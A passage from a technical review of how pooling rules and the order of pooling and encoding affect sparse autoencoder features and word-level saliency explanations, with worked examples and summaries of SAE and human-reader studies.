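Like the probing experiments, these comparisons measure how accurately a classifier predicts labels. None of them tests whether two pooling rules rank the same features highest.

Gallifant and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the lists could differ. They trained toxicity classifiers in five languages and compared the 20 most important features of each. The lists for two languages often shared about two to eight features, an overlap of 0.06 to 0.26 (shared features divided by all features on either list). Yet a classifier trained on English reached an F1 of 0.888 on Russian texts. The classifiers differed in training language, not pooling rule, but the result shows that quite different lists can support good predictions on the same task.

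Pooling can change the list earlier, when researchers choose which features a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the features whose average values differed most between the two classes. Suppose feature A has the value 10 at one token of every toxic message, feature B has the value 0.5 at 40 tokens of every toxic message, and both are zero everywhere else. With sum pooling, the difference is 10 for A and 20 for B, so a classifier limited to one feature would use B. With max pooling, the difference is 10 for A and 0.5 for B, so it would use A. Either classifier would label every message correctly, but researchers would get a different explanation of what makes a message toxic.

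Dividing by each feature's root mean square, as Dugan and colleagues do, removes this disagreement. If half of the messages are toxic, A and B then have the same difference under either rule, because each feature's pooled value is constant across the toxic messages. Real features vary from text to text, so the rules can still disagree after rescaling, but differences in scale may explain part of the apparent effect of pooling.

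Dugan and colleagues also tested whether their detector ranked features correctly, but only with max pooling. They measured how much each feature contributed to the detector's output, then had a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. The rank correlation between a feature's contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied texts. The test is demanding with max pooling because the rewrite has to remove every strong occurrence of the feature. If a feature has the values 5, 5 and 4.8 in a document, deleting one of the fives lowers the sum from 14.8 to 9.8 but leaves the max at 5.

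## Pooling before or after features are extracted

Researchers who sum or max-pool SAE features over a text usually run the SAE at each token and then combine the results. They can also average the raw activations first and run the SAE once on that average. The order matters because an SAE encoder is nonlinear. It sets most values to zero, so a feature can be active in one order and inactive in the other.

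Suppose an encoder subtracts a threshold of 2 from a feature's input and replaces negative results with zero. Four tokens give the feature inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0.

| Order | Intermediate values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, then average | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Average, then encode | 1, which is below the threshold | 0 |

### When encoding first gives the larger value

For a plain ReLU encoder, encoding first never gives the smaller value. Write *u*ₜ for the feature's input at token *t* after the encoder has applied its weights and bias. Averaging the activations first gives the feature the average of the *u*ₜ, since that part of the encoder is linear. ReLU is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and for any convex function

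ReLU((1/*n*) Σₜ *u*ₜ) ≤ (1/*n*) Σₜ ReLU(*u*ₜ)

ReLU(*u*) is never less than *u* and never less than zero, so the right-hand side is at least the average of the *u*ₜ and at least zero. The left-hand side is the larger of those two numbers, so it cannot exceed the right-hand side.

Let *P* be the sum of the positive *u*ₜ divided by *n*, and *N* the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones divided by *n*. Encoding first gives *P* and averaging first gives *P* − *N*, or zero if *N* is larger, so the gap between them is the smaller of *P* and *N*. In the example, the *u*ₜ are 2, −2, −2 and −2, so *P* is 0.5, *N* is 1.5 and the gap is 0.5. The two orders agree only if no token is above the threshold or none is below it, which is rare for an active feature in a long sentence.

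Many recent SAEs keep only the *K* strongest features and set the rest to zero, and for these the guarantee fails. Suppose *K* is 1:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second token | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Encode, then average | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average, then encode | 0 | 4 | 0 |

B is never the strongest feature at a token, so encoding first removes it. B's average of 4 is higher than the 2.5 of A and C, so averaging first keeps B and removes the other two. The inequality doesn't apply because B's value now depends on the other features, not only on its own input.

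The guarantee also fails for a cut-off that sets smaller values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, because the function jumps at the cut-off and so isn't convex. With a cut-off of 2 and inputs of 3 and 1.5, encoding first gives 3 and 0, which average 1.5, while averaging first gives 2.25.

### Token SAEs on averaged activations

An encoder trained on tokens may also handle averages badly, because an average over many tokens can be unlike the activation at any one of them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) measured this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two SAEs, one trained on token activations and the other on the average activation over each turn (one message in a conversation). Both had 32,768 features, with about 128 active per input. The table gives the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared size of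 the input, so 0 is perfect and an output of all zeros would score 1.

| SAE trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |

Each SAE does much worse on the other's inputs, and the turn-averaged SAE does worse on tokens than an output of all zeros.

Interpreto pools activations before any concept method runs, so users who ask for words or sentences get the average-first order. This is safe if they then train the concept method on the same pooled vectors. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) does this, training a small SAE, with 256 features of which 13 are active, on mean-pooled activations from GPT-2 Medium. Using an SAE already trained on individual tokens would be riskier, probably more so for sentences than for words of two or three tokens.

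### SAEs trained on chunks of text

The most detailed comparison is in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens from the Pile, a public text dataset. Each SAE had 65,536 features and was limited to an average of 128 active features per input. They cut documents into pairs of neighbouring chunks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and ran the model on each chunk separately, so no activation could contain information from the other chunk.

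Two of the SAEs encode tokens. BatchTopK reconstructs each token's activation, and Temporal also encourages some of its features to take similar values at neighbouring tokens. The other three encode the mean activation of a chunk but have different training targets:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the mean that it encoded.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the mean of the neighbouring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk does both, with 80% of the weight on its own chunk.

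Cross-Chunk is based on the idea that neighbouring passages often share a subject but not their wording, so features for the subject help to predict the neighbouring passage, while features for particular words mostly don't.

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, they gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages that strongly activated it, without identifying the SAE. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. In these samples, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. The 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so random sampling of features can't explain the difference.

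However, the criterion may favour broad features. A feature for medical writing passes easily because the subject is visible throughout every passage. A feature for a word that reverses the meaning of a claim could be just as meaningful, but it is harder to spot in ten passages on different subjects. The judge also didn't see activation values, which would have helped to locate what a token feature responded to.

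A related test, which scored how well descriptions matched features, has a clearer bias. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions, instructing it to give a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function and not to search for a trigger token. An accurate description of a feature for the word "design" would have broken these instructions. The steering test, in which Mean-Chunk scored highest, has the same problem. It adds a feature's direction to the model's activations and rates whether the output moves towards the feature's description, so a token feature can score badly because its description is wrong.

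### Finding related passages

In the retrieval test, Wang and colleagues ranked 749 candidates of equal length by how similar their features were to those of a given chunk, using cosine similarity. Only one candidate came from the same document as the chunk. Cross-Chunk ranked that candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token SAEs, and the 0.7% expected from random ranking.

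The query and the right candidate shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary, which makes matching by words difficult but not impossible. Two chunks with 100 distinct words each can still share 18 words. Chunks from the same document may also share a format or style that most of the other candidates lack.

Cross-Chunk has an advantage here because its training task, predicting another chunk of the same document, is close to the test. The order of pooling may matter too. For the token SAEs, Wang and colleagues encoded each token and then averaged the features, which gives a vector with many more active features than the roughly 128 of a chunk SAE. Keeping only the 128 strongest averaged features would have shown how much of the gap comes from this difference in the number of active features.

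A test on scientific papers helps separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the target. It used 2,048 arXiv papers from eight fields and looked at the ten papers with the most similar features to each one. The last column shows how accurately a majority vote of the ten nearest earlier papers classifies papers from 2023 or later.

| SAE | Neighbours from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
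|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk does no better than the token SAEs, so encoding averages alone did not improve these results. Cross-Chunk encodes the same averages but does about four points better than Mean-Chunk, which suggests the gain comes from the training target.

### Detecting reasoning without its usual words

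Backtracking means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. Writers often signal it with words like "wait", but "please wait by the entrance" involves no backtracking. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAE features detect the reasoning or just the words. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. They used 400 passages of each kind to choose one feature per SAE and kept the other 100 for testing.

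The same model then rewrote each test passage in two ways, one keeping the reasoning without the cue words and the other keeping the cue words without the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the BatchTopK and Temporal features each detected under 5%.

The words removed in the rewriting included those that had activated the token SAEs' features, but no one did the same for Mean-Chunk's feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the token baselines, and defend it by arguing that real examples of reasoning often lack obvious cue words. The test is good evidence that the chosen token features depended on particular words, but it doesn't show how Mean-Chunk would perform on rewrites aimed at its own weaknesses. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning.

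Backtracking is also only one of the five. Across all five, Wang and colleagues averaged the rate at which features detected reasoning without cue words and the rate at which they rejected cue words without reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk with other weights scored 59.2% to 64.0%. A detector that never responds would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning and reject all the cue words. The Joint-Chunk features beat that by 9 to 14 points, a much smaller margin than the backtracking result suggests.

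The pooling rule also influenced these results. A passage's score was the maximum over its tokens for the token SAEs and over its chunks for the chunk SAEs. In a 400-token passage, a token feature therefore had 400 chances to pass its cut-off, while a feature for 128-token chunks had only about three. Wang and colleagues set each cut-off so that at most 5% of 208 background documents passed, which meant token features needed higher cut-offs to offset their extra chances.

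Wang and colleagues then repeated the test after pooling the token features within 128-token chunks, taking the maximum over chunks and resetting the cut-offs. BatchTopK detected 31 percentage points less of the backtracking in the original passages but rejected 24 points more of the passages with only cue words. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points. The SAE and the chosen feature were the same as before, so pooling and the new cut-offs account for the whole change. They didn't repeat the feature selection, and a different feature might have been best under the new rule.

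### What changes along with the order

None of these comparisons isolates the order of pooling and encoding. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, BatchTopK and Mean-Chunk also differ in their training examples and in how many features they can use. The same billion tokens provided a billion examples for BatchTopK but about five million chunk averages for Mean-Chunk. BatchTopK could use 128 features per token, while Mean-Chunk could use 128 for an average of about 200 tokens. Cross-Chunk and Joint-Chunk also change the training target.

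Wang and colleagues also pooled raw activations only by the mean, so they did not test encoding a sum, max or signed max. A cleaner test of order would use the same SAE and texts to compare pooling before encoding with pooling after it. Der and colleagues made this comparison for reconstruction, but not for which features rank highest.

### Broad description and specific detail

Der and colleagues compared the features of their turn-averaged SAE with token features pooled by sum and by max. For each turn, they listed the 128 strongest features under each method, using descriptions written by Claude. In one test, a judge model had to pick the right turn out of ten from the descriptions alone. In two further tests, judges decided which lists best covered a 24-field summary of the turn, with fields such as topic, tone and intended audience. Each test used 2,000 turns and five lists, two of which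 came from a hybrid SAE and are left out here.

| Features | Right turn picked | Coverage comparisons won | Average coverage rank out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 |
| Token features, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 |
| Token features, max | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 |

Max-pooled features are best for identifying a turn, because rare details distinguish it from other turns. Turn-averaged features give the most complete general description. Neither sum nor max is clearly better on coverage, since max wins more of the pairwise comparisons but has the worse average rank.

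In one turn, the model had written that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to digit puzzles. The summed token features included ones for numbers and digits but none for errors. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand from a large set, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

The design of the coverage tests favours broad features. The model that wrote the summaries was told not to quote or paraphrase the text, so a feature for a specific word had little to match. The judges' verdicts were also unstable. Supplying the first words of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, lowered the turn-averaged features' win rate from 83.1% to 49.1% with Claude Sonnet and raised it from 62.7% to 82.7% with Claude Haiku. A text-similarity measure that used no judge also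 ranked turn-averaged features first, but by a small margin (0.663 against 0.647 for the sum and 0.617 for the max).

Training an SAE on turn averages may help less if each token is still encoded before pooling. The evidence comes from the hybrid SAE, in which half of the features were trained to reconstruct turn averages and the full set to reconstruct tokens. When Der and colleagues encoded each token and summed the features, about 99% of the top 128 came from the half trained on averages, yet this list won only 31.5% of its coverage comparisons. This evidence is weak because the hybrid had only half as many turn-level features and came a close second on text similarity, at 0.658.

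### What averaging loses

Averaging shrinks anything confined to one token. Suppose one component of the activation is 1 at all 100 tokens of a turn, and another is 1 at one token and 0 at the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01. SAE training minimises squared error, and leaving out the first component adds 1 to that error while leaving out the second adds 0.0001. An SAE limited to 128 features therefore reduces its error 10,000 times as much by representing the persistent component than by representing the brief one.

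This explains why SAEs trained on averages learn features for topic and style, and what they are likely to miss. One "not", one wrong digit in a date or one slur in a long post may change what a text means while barely changing the average. More of this information remains in the average if the model carries it into later tokens. Even then, the features can't show which token it came from.

Der and colleagues found a similar drawback when they traced how features in one layer affect features in later layers. Averaging over each turn makes the graph of these effects far smaller. A ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers instead of 128,000. But in 300 conversations, links between turn-averaged features predicted the effects of interventions less accurately than links between token features did. The turn-averaged features also explained less of the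 model's computation.

### Reasoning steps without averaging

SAEs for reasoning steps avoid this loss by not averaging. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, treat each sentence or line of a model's working as a step. Their encoder is a small language model that takes the preceding text and the step as input. A ReLU layer turns its final hidden state into features. A decoder then receives the preceding text and the features, and must reproduce the words of the step. Since the decoder already has the preceding text, the features only need to contain what the step adds.

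Yang and colleagues compared these features with token SAE features, which they took either from the step's last token or from all of its tokens, combined by a trained network. They trained probes on each set of features to predict properties of steps in two sets of mathematics problems. The step-level results here are for the version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Property | Simple baseline | Token SAE, last token | Token SAE, all tokens | Step-level SAE |
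|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Step is correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| Step follows logically, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 60.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K (tokens) | 28.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 |

The features predict a step's length almost perfectly because they are trained to hold enough information to reproduce the step, including where it ends. Yang and colleagues also took the labels from text that the decoder produced from the features, which makes the task easier. Predicting correctness and logic is a more informative test, and the results are mixed, with the token SAE ahead on correctness in MATH-500. Using all of the step's tokens beat using only the last one in all seven of the paper's comparisons, sometimes narrowly.

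These features are also much less sparse than those of the other SAEs. On average, 29% are active at each step in the Qwen version and 16% in a version built on Llama, compared with about 0.2% in the chunk SAEs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, use a simpler design. They split a model's reasoning at a delimiter and train an ordinary SAE on the activation at each delimiter token. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they found features linked to reflection, in which the model re-examines its earlier steps. The delimiter activation affects what the model does next, since removing the average direction of these features at the end of each step made the model reflect less, and strengthening that direction made it reflect more.

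| SAE | Unit | What it encodes | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der and colleagues | Conversation turn | Mean activation | The same mean |
| Wang and colleagues, Mean-Chunk | 32 to 512 tokens | Mean activation | The same mean |
| Wang and colleagues, Cross-Chunk | 32 to 512 tokens | Mean activation | The neighbouring chunk's mean |
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning step | Final hidden state | The words of the step |
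| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning step | Activation at the delimiter | The same activation |

The studies also use different models, texts and tests, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to pooling alone. None of them trained one SAE on the mean activations and another on the last-token activations of the same units, with the same target, so they don't show whether averaging or keeping the last token gives better features.

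## Studies of people reading word-level explanations

Researchers pool subword scores mainly to make them readable, but people may not interpret them as intended. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested the usual display, in which more important words have a stronger background colour.

Schuff and colleagues showed fifty crowdworkers 150 short English reviews each, with the words shaded in red. For one word in each review, the crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to a model that classified the review's sentiment. The shading was assigned at random, not taken from a model, so that long and short words would get the same range of colours.

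They analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden continuous score, which cut-off points divide into seven levels:

hidden score = *f*₁(colour) + *f*₂(word length) + … + adjustments for the participant and the sentence

Each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the data, and further terms allow pairs of factors to interact. If people responded only to colour, the curve for word length would be flat.

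Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think the rise occurs because longer words have a larger coloured area, and they only partly explain the fall. Participants also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, which suggests that they partly rated what they themselves found important.

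The length effect appeared in two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task, and the ratings levelled off at around 15 characters. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews with integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. In the second study, bar charts, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the length effect but not the effect of a word's rank within its sentence.

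### Neighbouring words

If "New" is dark red and "York" is pale, readers may think "York" is more important than its own colour indicates. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), using 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They showed random colours to 64 crowdworkers and SHAP scores from a real model to another 36. Word length again affected the ratings in both groups.

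The statistical model was of the same type, with four new terms for the colour of the neighbouring word, one for each combination of left or right and inside or outside a phrase. Two words counted as a phrase if they shared the smallest possible unit in the sentence's grammar and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. The *p*-values show how often chance alone would produce an effect at least this strong.

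| Neighbour | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Pulls the rating towards its own colour (*p* = 0.038) | No clear effect (0.49) |
| Left, no phrase | Pushes the rating away (0.002) | No clear effect (0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | No clear effect (0.58) | Pulls for pale words, pushes for medium ones (0.01) |
| Right, no phrase | Pushes the rating away (0.049) | No clear effect (0.06) |

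The two groups differ on which neighbour matters. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, while random colours don't. Testing four terms also makes a false positive more likely, and a common correction lowers the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.0125. Only the results with *p*-values of 0.002 and 0.01 meet that threshold, which rules out the effect of "New" on "York" in the random group. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that neighbours affect readers, but weak evidence about the direction of the effect.

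### Possible consequences for pooling

Neither study compared pooling rules, so what follows for pooling is inference.

Summing can give a split word a high score because it has several pieces, and readers may then see the word as even more important because it is long in print. In English, this length effect peaks at eight letters, so "dissonances", with 11, may gain little over "angular", with seven. It should gain more over short words such as "and". Switching from sum to mean would lower the scores of many split words but leave their coloured areas as large as before. Using bar charts instead of coloured words would remove the differences in area but leave the summed scores unchanged.

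The pooling rule can also change the colour of words that have only one token. Suppose the tokens of "dissonances" score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, "angular" is one token scoring 0.4, and the software gives the highest score the darkest colour. "Dissonances" gets 0.9 under the sum, so "angular" appears at 44% of full intensity. "Dissonances" gets only 0.3 under the mean, so "angular" appears at 100%. Schuff and colleagues found that people judge colours relative to the rest of the sentence, so readers would probably rate "angular" differently under the two rules.

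Readers may also combine adjacent words into a phrase whose score no one has computed. If "New" scores 0.6 and "York" 0.2, a reader whose impression of "York" shifts towards the score of "New" may see two moderately important words. The sum for the phrase would be 0.8, and deleting both words could change the model's output by a different amount. One participant in the study by Schuff and colleagues considered "it" meaningless outside the phrase "care of it", but concluded from the uncoloured gaps between the words that the model had judged "it" by itself. Colouring the gaps inside a phrase might therefore help to show that a score belongs to the whole phrase.

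Displaying subwords separately could produce the same blending within a word. Jacovi and colleagues tested only whole words, so their results don't show whether "dis" affects how people read "ances".

### Comparing words, phrases and sentences

Few studies have asked people to compare explanations with units of different sizes. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, showed 88 machine learning practitioners two explanations of a news summary. One scored whole sentences, and the other split some sentences into phrases. The participants had no statistically significant preference.

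This doesn't show that the two displays work equally well. If each participant chose one display, about 54 of the 88 (61%) would have had to choose the same one for the result to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller preference. All the participants also worked for one large technology company, and other readers may have different needs.

Preference is also a poor measure of understanding. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated LIME above integrated gradients on four of five criteria, but they guessed the classifier's predictions slightly better with integrated gradients, by 2.9%. A similar guessing task could test whether sentence scores help people more than word scores do.

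Highlighted words may also be the wrong kind of explanation for some tasks. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) studied fake-review detection with 166 participants. It compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model, whose prompt was based on how people said they judged reviews. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction and support for decisions. The two kinds of explanation differed in content as well as form, and the paper doesn't present the comparison as like-for-like, so it is weak evidence about which unit is best. But real and fake reviews often use the same words, and the people Naveed and colleagues interviewed looked for things like coherence and details of personal experience, which a different pooling rule can't supply.

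*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) had crowdworkers evaluate the top-ranked words from seven attribution methods and a random baseline, with five evaluations of each case. The same design could test whether the choice of pooling rule matters to readers, if the seven methods were replaced with a single method combined with several different pooling rules.

### Agreement with human highlights

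Researchers often ask people to mark the important words and then compare the marks with the scores, instead of showing people the explanations. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) use two measures of this agreement in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Both treat the human marks as a list with 1 for each marked token and 0 for the rest.

The first measure, macro F1, needs a cut-off. Sarti and colleagues count a token as selected if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average score in the text. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people marked, recall is the share of marked tokens that the method selected, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for marked and unmarked tokens. The second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), covers all cut-offs.

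Suppose an annotator marks only "dissonances" in the phrase "feature dissonances and angular melodic twists", which has eleven tokens. The method scores "dis" at 0.06, "son" at 0.04, "ances" at 0.90 and "angular" at 0.35, and every other token at zero. The cut-off is 0.39, so the method selects only "ances". Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Pooling the tokens into words first and then applying the same cut-off formula changes the result:

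| Unit and rule | F1 for marked part | Macro F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words, sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words, max or signed max | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words, mean | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The AUPRC here is the average of the precision at each marked token or word, going down the ranking. With sum or max pooling, "dissonances" is the only word selected, so the method appears perfect although it found only one of the word's three tokens. With mean pooling, "dissonances" scores 0.33 and ranks below "angular", and both pass the cut-off. Sarti and colleagues describe macro F1 as a lower bound on agreement and AUPRC as an upper bound, but in the last row AUPRC is lower than macro F1.

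Token-level measures also give more weight to words that are split into more tokens. If the annotator marks both "dissonances" and "angular", a method that selects only "dissonances" has a token-level recall of 3/4, while one that selects only "angular" has a recall of 1/4. At word level, both have a recall of 1/2. Comparing two models with different tokenizers is therefore fairer at word level, as long as both use the same pooling rule.

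Larger units can raise agreement too. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the rank correlation between the model's scores and one annotator's was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The paper draws no conclusion from the increase, because it is hard to establish which phrases should count as important. It also reports that words sometimes get extra importance when they share a phrase with an important word, probably because removing single words leaves ungrammatical text. Readers who mentally combine the scores of neighbouring words would then be combining scores that already overlap.

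People don't fully agree on which words support an explanation. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators marked the words that supported a given explanation for 201 pairs of sentences. Agreement was the number of words both people marked divided by the number either marked. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.889, but their agreement with the dataset's original highlights was 0.659 and 0.712. For a single text, those two lower values correspond to F1 scores of about 0.79 and 0.83. An attribution method with an F1 score of 0.8 against one set of highlights may therefore agree with it as well as another person would.

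### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Sarti and colleagues illustrate the difference with "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition". People would say that "report" explains the singular verb "has", but a model might rely on "A", since a singular noun must follow it. An attribution method that correctly highlighted "A" would then get no credit. A program that highlighted every noun and adjective, without running the model at all, might match people's highlights fairly well.

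A faithful explanation of a model's mistake may differ from the one a person would give. In one of Sarti and colleagues' examples, a translation model rendered "they" as the feminine French pronoun "elles", although the word referred to the king and Madam Elizabeth and should have been masculine. Their method traced the choice to "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. An annotator marking the words that determine the correct pronoun would have chosen the king and Madam Elizabeth instead. A pooling method that favoured those words would have raised agreement with the annotator but hidden the cause of the error.

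Annotators may also mark only what a study asks them to look for. One of Sarti and colleagues' datasets has labels for pronouns whose gender depends on earlier sentences. Their method also found French words for "you" whose formality depended on earlier sentences. The evaluation counted these as errors, although they were real effects of the context.

The same problem applies to comparisons of pooling rules. Zaman and Belinkov raised agreement with human highlights by switching from the mean to the norm, without changing the model. To test whether the new ranking is also closer to what the model used, researchers have to change the model's input or activations, for example by deleting the highest-scoring words.
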